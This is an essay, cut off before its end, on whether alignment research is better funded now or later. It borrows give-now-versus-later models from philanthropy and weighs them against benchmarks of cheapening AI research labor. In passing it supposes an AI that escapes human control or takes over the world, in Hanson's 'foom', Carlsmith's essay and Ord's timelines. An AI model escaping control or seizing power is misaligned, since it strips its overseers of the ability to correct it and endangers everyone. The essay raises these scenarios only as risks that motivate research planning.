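# Spending now or later on alignment research: how a question from philanthropy applies to research labor

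## What is the choice between giving now and giving later?

Giving now versus later is the choice between spending resources on a cause today and investing them to spend more in the future. A donor with $1 million for malaria prevention can buy bed nets this year, or she can invest the money in shares and buy bed nets in ten years. Waiting prevents more cases if the shares rise faster than the cost of preventing a case. Much of the writing on the question comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Some people now apply the same reasoning to the effort that goes into alignment research.

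Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of it looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people speak of their timelines, meaning the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates. AI systems have already begun to do research. When they do it in place of human researchers, it is called AI research labor, and funders pay for it mainly by paying for computing. If this labor becomes cheap and good enough, a foundation or a lab might get far more alignment research per dollar by waiting for it. A donor faces the same choice when deciding whether to give now or later. The donor's version is easier to start from because money, unlike a researcher's time, can be saved from year to year.

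### The basic rule

Suppose the donor will buy the same kind of result, say a life saved, whether she gives now or later. Her money grows at a yearly rate r, the real (inflation-adjusted) return on her investments. The cost of the result rises at a yearly rate c. Each year there is also a chance h, the risk of non-use, that something destroys the money, diverts it or makes it useless before she spends it.

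After T years, each dollar has become e^(rT) dollars, the result costs e^(cT) times what it did, and the money has survived with probability e^(−hT). Put together, waiting multiplies what a dollar achieves by

e^((r − c − h)T)

Anything above 1 favors waiting. With r = 5%, c = 2%, h = 1% and T = 10, the exponent is 0.2 and the factor is about 1.22, so the patient donor expects to do 22% more good. Raise h to 3% and the factor is exactly 1. At 5% it falls to 0.82, and she would have done better to give at once. Longer waits stretch the difference: over fifty years, an h of 1% gives a factor of 2.7 and an h of 5% gives 0.37. (All this is for a donor small enough that her own giving doesn't change the price. A large one runs into diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra unit spent in the same period to achieve less than the one before, and has to think about a whole schedule of spending.)

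The economist Philip Trammell's *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018) states the rule using only r and c, for a giver who expects to learn nothing over time about where to give. A giver can include h by subtracting it from the return. In an example from a commenter on the forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a giver who thinks they have a 1% chance of losing their money each year would treat a 5.2% return as 4.2%.

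The same post shows how much the answer depends on c. It supposes that the donor gives cash to the world's poor and that a dollar's benefit is inversely proportional to what the recipient already consumes, as a logarithmic utility function implies. Then c is the growth rate of poor people's incomes. The income threshold for the poorest tenth of the world rose 2.62% a year over the past 35 years, while global shares returned about 5.2% a year over the past 125, so waiting is clearly better. But the author concedes in the comments that the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes uses a utility function in which the benefit falls off faster, with an exponent of 1.59 instead of 1. For a small donation, that raises c to about 4.2%. A 1% risk of loss then cancels nearly all of the remaining gain from waiting, which makes giving now and giving later about equally good.

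For other kinds of charity c can be higher still, or negative. Readers of Trammell's 2018 post brought up an argument by Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell that childhood vaccination was the best buy of the 1960s but donors have since used up that opportunity, because 80% of children now get their vaccines and the rest are very hard to reach. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell gave a counterexample in which learning made it cheaper to save a life. GiveWell's top malaria charity had for a while saved a life for roughly $3,400, and GiveWell then found another that did it for about $2,000.

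### Trammell's case for patience

Patient philanthropy is the view that donors who value future benefits as much as present ones should often invest for a long time before giving. Trammell argues for it by first asking why interest rates are as high as they are.

Suppose an ordinary investor can turn $1 today into $1.07 next year. She saves until one more dollar saved seems as worthwhile to her as one more dollar spent. If she cared about next year's wellbeing as much as this year's, she would reach that point when a unit of wellbeing costs 7% more next year. But people are impatient. If she discounts next year's wellbeing by 2% simply because it comes later, she stops saving sooner, when the cost of wellbeing is rising by only 5% a year. The market still pays 7%, so a donor without her impatience can invest, wait a year, and do about 2% more good for someone just like her. Economists call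 her 2% discount the rate of pure time preference (the "RPTP" of Trammell's title). People also tend to care less about their descendants than about themselves, which widens the gap between the market return and the growth in the cost of wellbeing.

If δ is the market's impatience and r = c + δ, then r − c − h simplifies to δ − h, so waiting is better as long as other people's impatience exceeds the risk of non-use. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a cursory look at long-lived foundations and religious orders had given him a very tentative figure of 0.5% a year for expropriation and drift from the founder's values. With δ at 2%, that leaves 1.5% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 4.5 over a century. He accepted that the argument for waiting would fail if the risk rate were higher than the market's impatience.

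He also thinks uncertainty about h helps the patient donor, and the arithmetic supports this over long periods. A fund known to face a 2% yearly risk has a 14% chance of lasting a century. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the average is still 2%, but the chance of lasting a century is 51%, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is zero.

The cost of helping the poor may rise faster than 7%, as it might in a country that is catching up quickly, but Trammell argues that this can't go on forever. However expensive the best charity becomes, a donor can always give the money to ordinary investors instead, and by the argument above the cost of helping them rises more slowly than the interest rate. So c may exceed r for one or several decades, but its long-run average can't. In the interview he worked out how long it would take for this fallback to do more good than giving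 now. Suppose typical investors in rich countries get 2% richer every year and the fund grows at 4.4%. After 279 years those investors are 250 times richer and the fund is 165,000 times larger, and giving it to them produces slightly more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He uses this example to put an upper limit on how long the catch-up objection can hold, not as a recommendation. It assumes a utilitarian who gives no extra weight to the badly off and a utility curve that never quite goes flat.

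Taken literally, the reasoning implies that a donor should invest forever and never give. Trammell responds that the opportunity to invest must end at some point, because someone is about to seize the money, good investments run short, or the world is about to end. In the last case, the best plan would be to invest until the final day and then give everything away. That would be possible for a donor who knew the date, but much harder for one who had only a probability distribution over it.

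The presence of other funders strengthens the case for waiting. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models several funders who pay for the same public good but have different discount rates, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less because it comes later or may not come at all. In the simplest versions of the model, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later. Because returns diminish and impatient funders already spend in the early years, patient funders do more good by saving their money for the later years. A patient funder may therefore invest everything for a long time, and its relative gain from doing so is larger if it starts with a smaller share of the total budget. Impatient funders also benefit, since they can spend first and leave the later years to others. *Discounting for patient philanthropists*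 (Trammell, 2020) had already concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

This argument depends on δ being real. One reader of the 2018 post found it odd that financial advisers ask clients about their tolerance for risk but never about their impatience. Trammell conceded that this was the most likely way for his argument to fail, and that some economists think apparent impatience is mostly a reaction to the uncertainty of future payoffs. He judged that the evidence, on balance, favors genuine impatience. If he is wrong, the donor's advantage over the market shrinks toward zero, and even a small h is enough to favor giving now.

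### Two objections

In December 2025 Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, attacked the idea from two sides.

One objection to giving later is that recipients could invest the money themselves. A foundation that puts $10 billion in an index fund returning 7% a year would have $8.68 trillion to give away in 2126, a century from now. If it gave the $10 billion to poor people today and they bought the same fund, they and their heirs would have the same amount in 2126 and would have controlled it all along. If they chose to spend the money on food or medicine instead, that would presumably be because it did them more good. On this view, waiting only appears to have more impact because the donor counts the investment returns as part of the gift.

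Trammell replied in the comments that his argument addresses this point. Recipients are also impatient and give their descendants' interests less weight than their own, so doing what is best for all of them together means being more patient than the living would choose. Another commenter, groundsloth, added that money meant for people a century from now shrinks if it passes through three generations who each spend some of it. The foundation can therefore deliver something that a gift today can't. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it is a lot to expect a donor to overrule the people she is helping for the sake of people not yet born. Recipients may also have better investments than the donor does. A third commenter cited trials of cash transfers in which a durable tin roof returned at least 19% a year. Groundsloth answered that such gains fade between generations and don't compound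 the way shares do.

Bouchard's other objection is about cost. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so even at the higher figure, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives now. Suppose that in a hundred years the poorest countries are as rich as the United States is today, and that saving a life there costs $7.5 million, as it does in the United States. The fund's $8.68 trillion would then save 1.16 million lives, 36% fewer. In terms of the rule, c is slightly above r, because the fund has grown 868-fold while the cost of saving a life has grown almost 1,400-fold. Bouchard admits that the comparison is highly sensitive to guesses about growth. If saving a life in the future cost less than about $4.8 million, waiting would save more lives.

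Trammell's best answer is that he never claimed a hundred years was the right wait. His argument implies only that some later date is probably better than today, so giving now could still be better than giving in 2126. That may be right, but a donor can't act on "some later date", and if that date is several centuries away, h has to stay below δ the whole time. For anyone deciding what to do with actual money, the cost objection seems the more serious of the two, because it depends on an estimate of c and doesn't require a view about whose preferences count.

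### From money to research effort

Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that the timing question applies to work as well as donations, and that people can spend any fraction of their resources in any period rather than choosing only between now and later. For alignment, the resource is research effort, from people or AI systems, and c is the yearly change in the effort needed to produce a given research result.

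In global poverty, the debate is over a percentage point or two, but AI could make research cheaper so quickly that c is strongly negative. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given alignment result halves every year, which makes c about −69%. With r and h still at 5% and 1%, waiting two years multiplies what a dollar buys by about 4.3. The donor in the first example, gaining 2% a year, would need 73 years to do as well.

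But there may be a date after which spending no longer helps. If developers build AGI and it pursues the wrong goals, alignment research that arrives a year later may be worth nothing. Convergence Analysis describes such cases as windows of opportunity, which favor direct work now if they will soon close and saving if they have yet to open. In 2020, Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has an important and fleeting opportunity to spend, and that AI might also make everyone so rich that there would be nothing left for saved philanthropic money to fund. He thought AI could also favor saving, by raising investment returns or making long-lived institutions safer.

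One could include the deadline in h, but a constant h assumes the same risk every year, and few people's timelines look like that. Keeping the deadline separate also makes the trade-off easier to see. In the halving example, waiting two years is still better unless the chance that the deadline arrives first is above roughly 77%. That threshold is too high because it values a result in two years as much as the same result today, even though later research may build on earlier research.

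Trammell edited his 2018 post to clarify that its argument doesn't apply to research funding. The post considered a donor whose spending raises welfare at about the time the money is spent. In that case, the market links c to r, and the two differ by the rate of impatience. The cost of an alignment result has no such link to the interest rate. It can halve in a year, and it becomes infinite once the deadline passes.

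## Can research labor be saved up the way money can?

The basic rule for giving now or later assumes a resource that survives and grows when left alone. Money in an index fund does that, but a researcher who sits out 2027 can't do two years' work in 2030 to make up for it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models how fast donors should spend on AI safety. A reader, Alex HT, asked whether the model would also work for labor, because the field seemed to be running short of people well before it ran short of money. Dickens answered that nobody can save up labor, except by turning it into capital and later turning the capital back into labor.

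### Turning labor into something that keeps

The most literal way to store a year of research is to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating the income. Suppose an alignment researcher costs $200,000 a year to employ and could save $100,000 by working at a bank for a year instead. If she invests the money at 5%, she has about $163,000 after ten years. The cost of employing a researcher has meanwhile risen by 2% a year to about $244,000, so her savings buy eight months of research in exchange for the year she gave up. She would have to wait about 24 years to get the whole year back. Someone who could save $1 million a year would come out far ahead, but because of the salary rather than the waiting, since that money would pay for five researchers immediately.

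The example also assumes that there are people to hire. Dickens pointed out that converting money into research labor is inefficient if a funder can't find enough talented people, however much the fund has grown.

A researcher can also spend time building skills. If two years of study make her 50% more productive, she makes up the lost time after four more years of work and comes out ahead after that. If AGI arrives in year five, or she leaves the field by then, she will have done less research than if she had not studied.

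Recruiting can return much more, because recruits can recruit others. But people leave, somebody has to train the newcomers, and growth slows once the most interested people have joined. Tools, such as software for running experiments on AI models, avoid the problem of people leaving, but they go out of date when the models change, and a tool saves no labor if the problem it was built for never arises.

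Whichever form the labor takes, someone eventually has to use it to do research. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) calls it obvious that movement building (work to bring more people and resources to a cause) can't always be better than direct work.

### Hanson and Dai on waiting

In 2019, people on the discussion site LessWrong argued over whether alignment could wait. The economist Robin Hanson had written that the main reason for society to worry about AI now was still "foom", in which a single AI goes through an intelligence explosion and takes over the world. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that starts when AI systems do most AI research. Wei Dai responded with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which lists reasons to start early that don't depend on foom. One is that alignment may make AI systems much more expensive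 to design and run, so if the first human-level systems aren't aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.

Hanson replied in the comments that even if some problems will need work eventually, people will know a lot more later, and if they can trade resources today for many more resources later, "the temptation to wait should be strong." He made an exception for foom, because it would come with little warning. In other scenarios he expected warning signs, after which people could move a lot of resources to the problem. Until then he thought a few people should keep watch, and he objected to calls for much more than that. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, his later post, gives an example of early trouble. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. He was less confident about an AI that ran an army, because it might do substantial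 damage first.

Dai answered that the advice to wait doesn't work for researchers or for funders. Researchers can't create more alignment researchers in the future by not working on alignment today. Funders can save their money, but once the warning signs are clear, others will provide plenty. Dai expected it to be as hard then as now to turn money into qualified researchers, so the saved money would achieve little. This is an example of crowding out, the loss of a donor's influence when much more money from others enters the same field. Hanson replied that if nobody can influence the allocation of anything, there is nothing to debate. Dai responded that people could still move money and talent, for example to some other altruistic cause today.

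Dai is right that idle researchers don't produce new ones. But researchers who put off research can use the time to teach or recruit new ones, so Dai's point does little to show that research labor can't be saved up. The argument about funders is stronger, though it depends on money remaining a poor substitute for talent.

Another commenter used the same idea to divide the work between current and later donors. The commenter argued that if foom and a slower arrival are equally likely, and the slower one would attract ten times the funding, today's donors should prepare for foom and leave the slower case to the more reluctant donors who come later.

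Several people doubted that resources could make up for lost time. Hanson had said that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources and that alignment didn't look like an exception. One reply was that a thousand times more resources hadn't made scientific fields progress a thousand times faster, perhaps because a few very talented and motivated people do most of the important work, or because coordination gets harder as a field grows. Another commenter guessed that a software project's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, going from 10 programmers to 100 only doubles the output, while giving the original 10 ten times as long multiplies it by ten.

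Hanson and Dai also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Hanson thought it "isn't remotely close". Dai cited forecasts of a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within 10 years and 35% within 20, which Hanson called crazy and offered to bet against. Dai admitted to knowing no really good argument for AGI within a few decades, but worried that safe alignment might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century. Hanson's premise now looks much less plausible. By March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, considered it debatable whether the best AI systems already counted as AGI. People who favor waiting can therefore no longer rely on AGI being far off.

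### Ord's case for building capacity first

Five years before the LessWrong exchange, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considered what people should do with their time if they put off research. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and AI is his main example. He describes five effects that make an hour of work more or less valuable depending on when it happens.

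The reason to delay is nearsightedness, meaning that people can see better what would help as a threat gets closer. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find out later that another risk was more important, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation.

The other effects favor starting early, at least for some kinds of work. Course setting means finding out that a field is going in the wrong direction and redirecting it, which is worth more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers education, political influence, better organization and anything else that brings a lasting gain for little upkeep. Growth means using labor to get more labor. Ord thought that investing an hour's earnings in the stock market might pay for twice as much labor two or three decades later, but that an early hour of movement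 building could well produce a hundred extra hours. A movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Serial depth matters when research has to go through many stages in order, just as a builder has to finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

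Ord also guessed, without calculating, that specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later, because it could easily address the wrong risk or later tools would make the same work easier. Labor spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He suggested that quantitative models might improve on these guesses. He advised shifting the next decade's work toward course setting, self-improvement and growth, and concentrating on specific risks in the decades after that. Career advice would also change over time, from movement building to accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, give the field academic standing or help it raise money.

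One reader objected in 2014 that a movement needs something to build itself around, and that it will attract people who want to do research if it does interesting research, but people who like to talk if it only talks about research. The reader also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning can't. Finally, the reader thought that a movement might disband, or its members lose interest, before the time for research came, which is the risk of non-use applied to people instead of money.

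Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI within about 25 years, by 2040, or within 35 years, by 2050, among leading AI researchers. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour of labor becomes about 95 hours over 25 years, close to Ord's figure of a hundred, but only about 6 hours over ten years and 2.5 over five. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem over five years, since researchers can study systems much like the ones they are worried about. So with less time left, building capacity is worth less and direct research is worth more.

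Ord's estimate is close to that old survey's. In 2026 he gave a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. But twelve years have passed since the essay, so the decade his original schedule set aside for building capacity is over, and the median is only about twelve years away. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives within five years.

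He still sees value in slow projects. He estimates that a book that takes five years to have an impact keeps about 80% of its expected value, and he thinks people working on AI probably underrate projects of this length, such as founding research fields and training students. He also expects AI safety to be more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

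In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, reshared Ord's 2014 essay and asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly since then. He polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research. The commenter Mjreard leaned toward yes, while acknowledging that the decade had been a marked success. Mjreard thought the movement still had less talent and power than it needed for big problems, and had repeatedly taken resources from efforts that were good at producing growth. Ulf Graf also thought more growth might have been worthwhile, along the lines of the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages students to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer largely on a belief that people with short timelines have too much influence on the discussion. None of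 them tried to estimate the value of the decade's research, and without such an estimate it is hard to say whether Ord's advice was right.

### Dickens's calculation for labor

Capacity-building means using labor or money now to increase the labor or money available later. When Alex HT explained that recruiting people to work on AI is a kind of investment, Dickens agreed and reran his model with labor in place of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labor it would need, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. In this model, the best plan was to spend all labor on capacity-building until 2050 and then spend about 30% of each decade's labor on direct research.

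The plan requires a long wait because research labor growing at 20% a year takes about 25 years to increase a hundredfold. A field that had 1% of the labor it needs in 2021 would have enough by about 2046. If AGI arrived in 2031, the field would have only about 6%.

Dickens noticed that this version treated an hour of research like a dollar, which is gone once spent, even though a person who does research this year can do more next year. He changed the program so that the labor assigned to research shrank by 3% a year, to account for people who retire or quit. A group that spends ten years on research then ends up with 74% of its original workforce, while one that spends them on capacity-building ends up with 6.2 times as much. The best plan was still to do only capacity-building for three decades, then spend about 30% of each decade's labor on research from 2050 through 2080, and return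 almost entirely to capacity-building after that. He said he wasn't sure he was modeling this correctly.

His doubts seem justified. A 20% return multiplies the workforce by 237 over three decades, and the calculation doesn't allow for the plateau that Ord expected. The money model also assigns value to whatever is left after AGI arrives, which makes some sense for a donor's savings but much less for a stock of alignment researchers. The most awkward problem is that, if 2050 is the median date, there is an even chance that AGI arrives before anyone has done any of the research. Presumably this is acceptable in the model because so small a field would probably have failed in those cases anyway, but it means the plan relies on long timelines.

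### Labor and capital in one model

Nuño Sempere and Trammell studied both resources together in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021). They describe a social movement that has capital, which earns a return r, and labor, which shrinks at a rate d as members leave or die. The productivity of labor rises at a rate γ, as it does in the wider economy. The movement can use labor and capital for direct work, such as delivering malaria nets, or to recruit members. In one version, members can also earn to give, and the movement can hire outsiders.

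Direct work has diminishing returns, and a parameter η determines how quickly they set in. At η = 0 there are none, and at η = 1 the benefit rises with the logarithm of the work done. The movement's discount rate, ρ, combines any preference for earlier benefits with the yearly risks of expropriation, changing values and existential catastrophe. Sempere and Trammell call the movement patient if

ρ < r − γη

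With r = 5%, γ = 2% and η = 1, for example, a movement is patient if its discount rate is below 3%.

In the long run, the number of members in a patient movement settles at a constant, with fixed shares doing direct work and recruiting. Spending on both activities keeps rising exponentially, but it rises faster for the one where money substitutes better for labor, which eventually takes nearly the whole budget. If that activity is recruiting, the movement ends up spending almost all of its money on finding more members, a state Sempere and Trammell call "Ponzi-esque."

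Capital can therefore pile up without limit while labor can't. In the comments on *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, one of the authors explained why, using a simplified equation for the yearly change in labor L:

L′ = −dL + f(aL, bK)

Here K is capital, a and b are the shares of labor and capital that go to recruiting, and f is the number of recruits they bring in. Departures rise in proportion to the size of the movement. If recruitment rises more slowly, and extra money can't replace the recruiters, departures eventually catch up with recruitment. For example, a movement that loses 5% of its members a year and can never recruit more than 500 a year can't grow past 10,000. If recruitment instead depends on the square root of labor multiplied by capital, a more generous assumption, money can keep the movement growing forever. The author said case studies of real movements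 could overturn the result.

The model also counts against storing labor as money. Once a patient movement has enough capital, it does better to hire outsiders and have its own members do direct work or recruit, so earning to give should eventually disappear. Trammell and Sempere rejected Trammell's earlier argument, from his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, that earning to give was still highly valuable because donors could invest until money was scarce again. They still see a place for earning to give early on, when capital is short, and for people who are far better at earning than at direct work.

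A commenter objected that capital is also lost over time, since donors leave and organizations drift from their original values. One of the authors replied that this amounts to a lower r, which doesn't change the main results but makes it more plausible that a movement is impatient.

Impatience is probably the right assumption for alignment research. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years is about 4.5% a year. If its arrival ends the period in which alignment research helps, this rate alone puts ρ above the 3% threshold in the example, and the results for patient movements don't apply. Sempere and Trammell also left out research that makes later work more efficient, which could be a large part of the value of starting alignment research early.

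Neither their model nor Dai's reply to Hanson includes a way to buy research without finding a person to do it. AI research labor would provide one, because it needs computing instead of recruits. The researcher who took the bank job gave up a year of research, and the resulting $163,000 bought eight months. If AI systems could do equally good research at a tenth of the cost, the same money would buy about 6.7 years.

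## Does cheaper research labor in the future justify waiting?

If AI systems will soon do a researcher's year of work for a small sum, a lab can buy far more research by waiting than by paying a salary today. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, and that by 2030 AI systems can do equally good work for $2,000 a year. A lab that hires her in 2027 gets one year of research for its $200,000. If it keeps the money until 2030, it gets a hundred years of research. It also doesn't have to find or train a hundred people, which was the main difficulty with storing research labor as money. Some people apply the same argument to the endowments of large donors.

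Those who favor waiting often expect most alignment research to happen at "crunch time", the last stretch before AI systems become powerful enough to be dangerous. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to think AI systems will have to do much of it. Learning how to build a superintelligence safely could take an enormous amount of work, and if AI systems are by then speeding up the development of even more capable ones, human researchers will be too slow and too few to keep up. He also expects that any AI system able to escape human control could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. So somebody will probably have systems good enough for the work, at least for a while, before anyone loses control of one.

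Carlsmith thinks people should try very hard to make the automation succeed, not just wait for it, and he lists many ways it could fail. But if he is right about how much of the work AI systems will do, it is fair to ask why anyone should pay human wages for it now.

### From the price of labor to the price of a result

Research labor is only part of what a result costs. Suppose a result costs $100,000 today, of which $70,000 is research labor, $20,000 is computing for the experiments and $10,000 pays people to check the work. If only the price of research labor falls, halving each year, then after three years that labor costs $8,750, the rest still costs $30,000, and the total is $38,750. The same budget then buys about 2.6 times as many results, even though research labor is eight times cheaper.

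In general, if labor makes up a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, a dollar buys

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as much as before. Even free labor can't push this above 1/(1 − s), which is 3.3 in the example.

The work may also come too late. If there is a 30% chance each year that the deadline passes, the chance of still being in time after three years is 34%, and waiting is expected to achieve 0.89 times as much as spending now. At 20% a year, the chance of being in time is 51%, and waiting is expected to achieve 1.32 times as much. The two options are equal at a yearly chance of about 27%.

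Three years isn't necessarily the right wait, however:

| Years waited | Cost of the result | Results per dollar (today = 1) | Expected gain, 20% yearly chance of being too late | Expected gain, 30% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | $65,000 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 2 | $47,500 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 3 | $38,750 | 2.58 | 1.32 | 0.89 |
| 4 | $34,375 | 2.91 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
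| 5 | $32,188 | 3.11 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

At a 20% annual risk, the best wait is two years, and the advantage of waiting is nearly gone by the fifth year. Even at 30%, waiting one year is slightly better than not waiting. The first halving saves $35,000 and the fifth only about $2,200, while the risk takes the same fraction every year. Investment returns, which the table leaves out, help a little. At 5% a year, they would raise the 0.89 to about 1.03. So falling labor prices can justify a short wait much more easily than a long one.

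The table also assumes that a result is worth the same whenever it arrives and that work done today does not affect how productive the cheap labor will be.

### Does AI labor add to human work or multiply it?

The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two views of how human and AI research labor combine. In the additive view, alignment requires a certain total amount of research, and people do some of it while AI systems do the rest. In the multiplicative view, people become research managers, and what the AI systems achieve depends on how well those managers can direct them and judge their output. If H is the human contribution and A is the AI contribution, total research is H + A in the additive view and H × A in the multiplicative one.

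Suppose people produce 10 units of research a year, and AI systems will produce 500 a year from 2030. If the human and AI contributions simply add up, three years of human work before 2030 produce 30 units, which the AI systems would match in about three weeks. Suppose instead that the 500 depends on human understanding, and that three years of research make people 30% better at directing the systems. Output then rises to 650 a year, so the early work adds 150 units every year. In the post, each bit of understanding that people gain today is worth ten times as much research at crunch time. That number is only an illustration, but the first view favors waiting and the second favors doing research now.

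A commenter on the post doubted that human supervision would be a bottleneck for long. They preferred work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, because it would let developers use more powerful models without taking on more risk. The post's author replied that nobody can estimate a model's risk well enough to hold it constant, and that doing so would itself take fundamental research. Another reader, who supported the multiplicative view, said language models had helped them only on questions they could almost answer already, because otherwise they couldn't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one.

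Both views seem too simple. Human understanding can multiply AI output only while people are the bottleneck. Carlsmith describes how an automated research process could eventually run on its own while people evaluate its output as it appears and step in only when they see a problem. A better-informed supervisor would then still make the work safer but would no longer speed it up much. Also, only some human skills multiply AI output. The ability to recognize a bad experiment may become more valuable, but someone who has spent three years running experiments by hand has practiced work that AI systems will do anyway.

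Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides research work in about the same way. Africa, who works on alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, argued in March that AI systems automate a task sooner if its output is easy to verify, its goal is clear, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful and it draws on few fields. Running an experiment to a specification meets all of these conditions, and he expected AI systems to take over nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months. Turning a vague worry into a precise question meets few of them, as when a researcher tries to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. For that kind of work, he expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive, with no larger jump within 18 months. In the forum post's terms, running experiments is additive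 and the judgment needed to frame such questions is multiplicative. Africa concluded that funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments and spend heavily on those with good judgment, whose value rises as execution gets cheaper.

He admitted that he had little quantitative evidence about the harder kinds of work. More has appeared since March.

### Where AI labor is already cheap

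*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI models choose experiments. It consists of eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposes experiments and draws conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the tasks under the same conditions. They compared 20 models with the best expert attempt on each task.

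Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, while an expert cost $9,123, or 32 times as much, mostly because of salary. The gap may be able to grow, since in preliminary experiments a minor software change that reused earlier text more efficiently cut the cost of running the model under test about fivefold without affecting its performance.

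The trend favors waiting even more. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4 and its cost rose by about 50%, though the efficiency gain could have been due to chance. According to their trend line, waiting six weeks would have given a user the same improvement.

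Choosing experiments better also reduces the cost of computing, which the worked example held fixed. If a 2.3-fold gain applied to the $20,000 of computing, the result would cost about $27,400 after three years instead of $38,750. Even with a 30% chance each year of being too late, waiting three years would then be worthwhile, with an expected gain of 1.25.

But the models' final scores with the full budget have improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human experts invented anything in their 40 hours of computing either, so this result is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people than it may seem.

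A more serious limitation for alignment is that every task came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts had worked with the score available, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Still, most alignment researchers don't have a score that tells them within ten minutes whether they are making progress, so the factor of 32, which holds for well-specified experimental work, shouldn't be applied to the whole field.

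Whether agents are better value than people also depends on the size of the budget. The research group METR (2026) compared the two on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person around 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500. METR then ran AI agents on the same problem and estimated their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value. It was between zero and $3,000 for the agents tested. Agents achieved more than people for the same money below that budget but less above it, because they ran out of improvements they could find.

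These horizons are probably out of date. The Decoder pointed out that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, though it also called the horizons tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort in the contest. The breakdown of costs may stay accurate for longer. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents more computing power than they could use efficiently. If labor is 20% of the cost of a result, making it free cuts the total by only 20%. A funder who expects AI labor to become nearly free should therefore look closely at what the experiments will cost.

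AI agents can also become more capable without becoming cheaper relative to people. A common measure of their progress is how long a person would take to do the tasks they can complete. Ord observed that if this length and the cost of running an agent on such tasks both triple every year, the agent's price relative to a person's stays the same. If costs rise faster, the agent becomes more expensive relative to a person even as it improves. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by reporting costs on fixed tasks, on which the best model is far cheaper than people. It is less clear whether the same holds for projects that take weeks.

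### Results that money can't buy yet

Money can buy a result only if someone can produce it. In another note from July, METR (2026) made this point about measures of cost-efficiency, noting that the spending needed to reach a target score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

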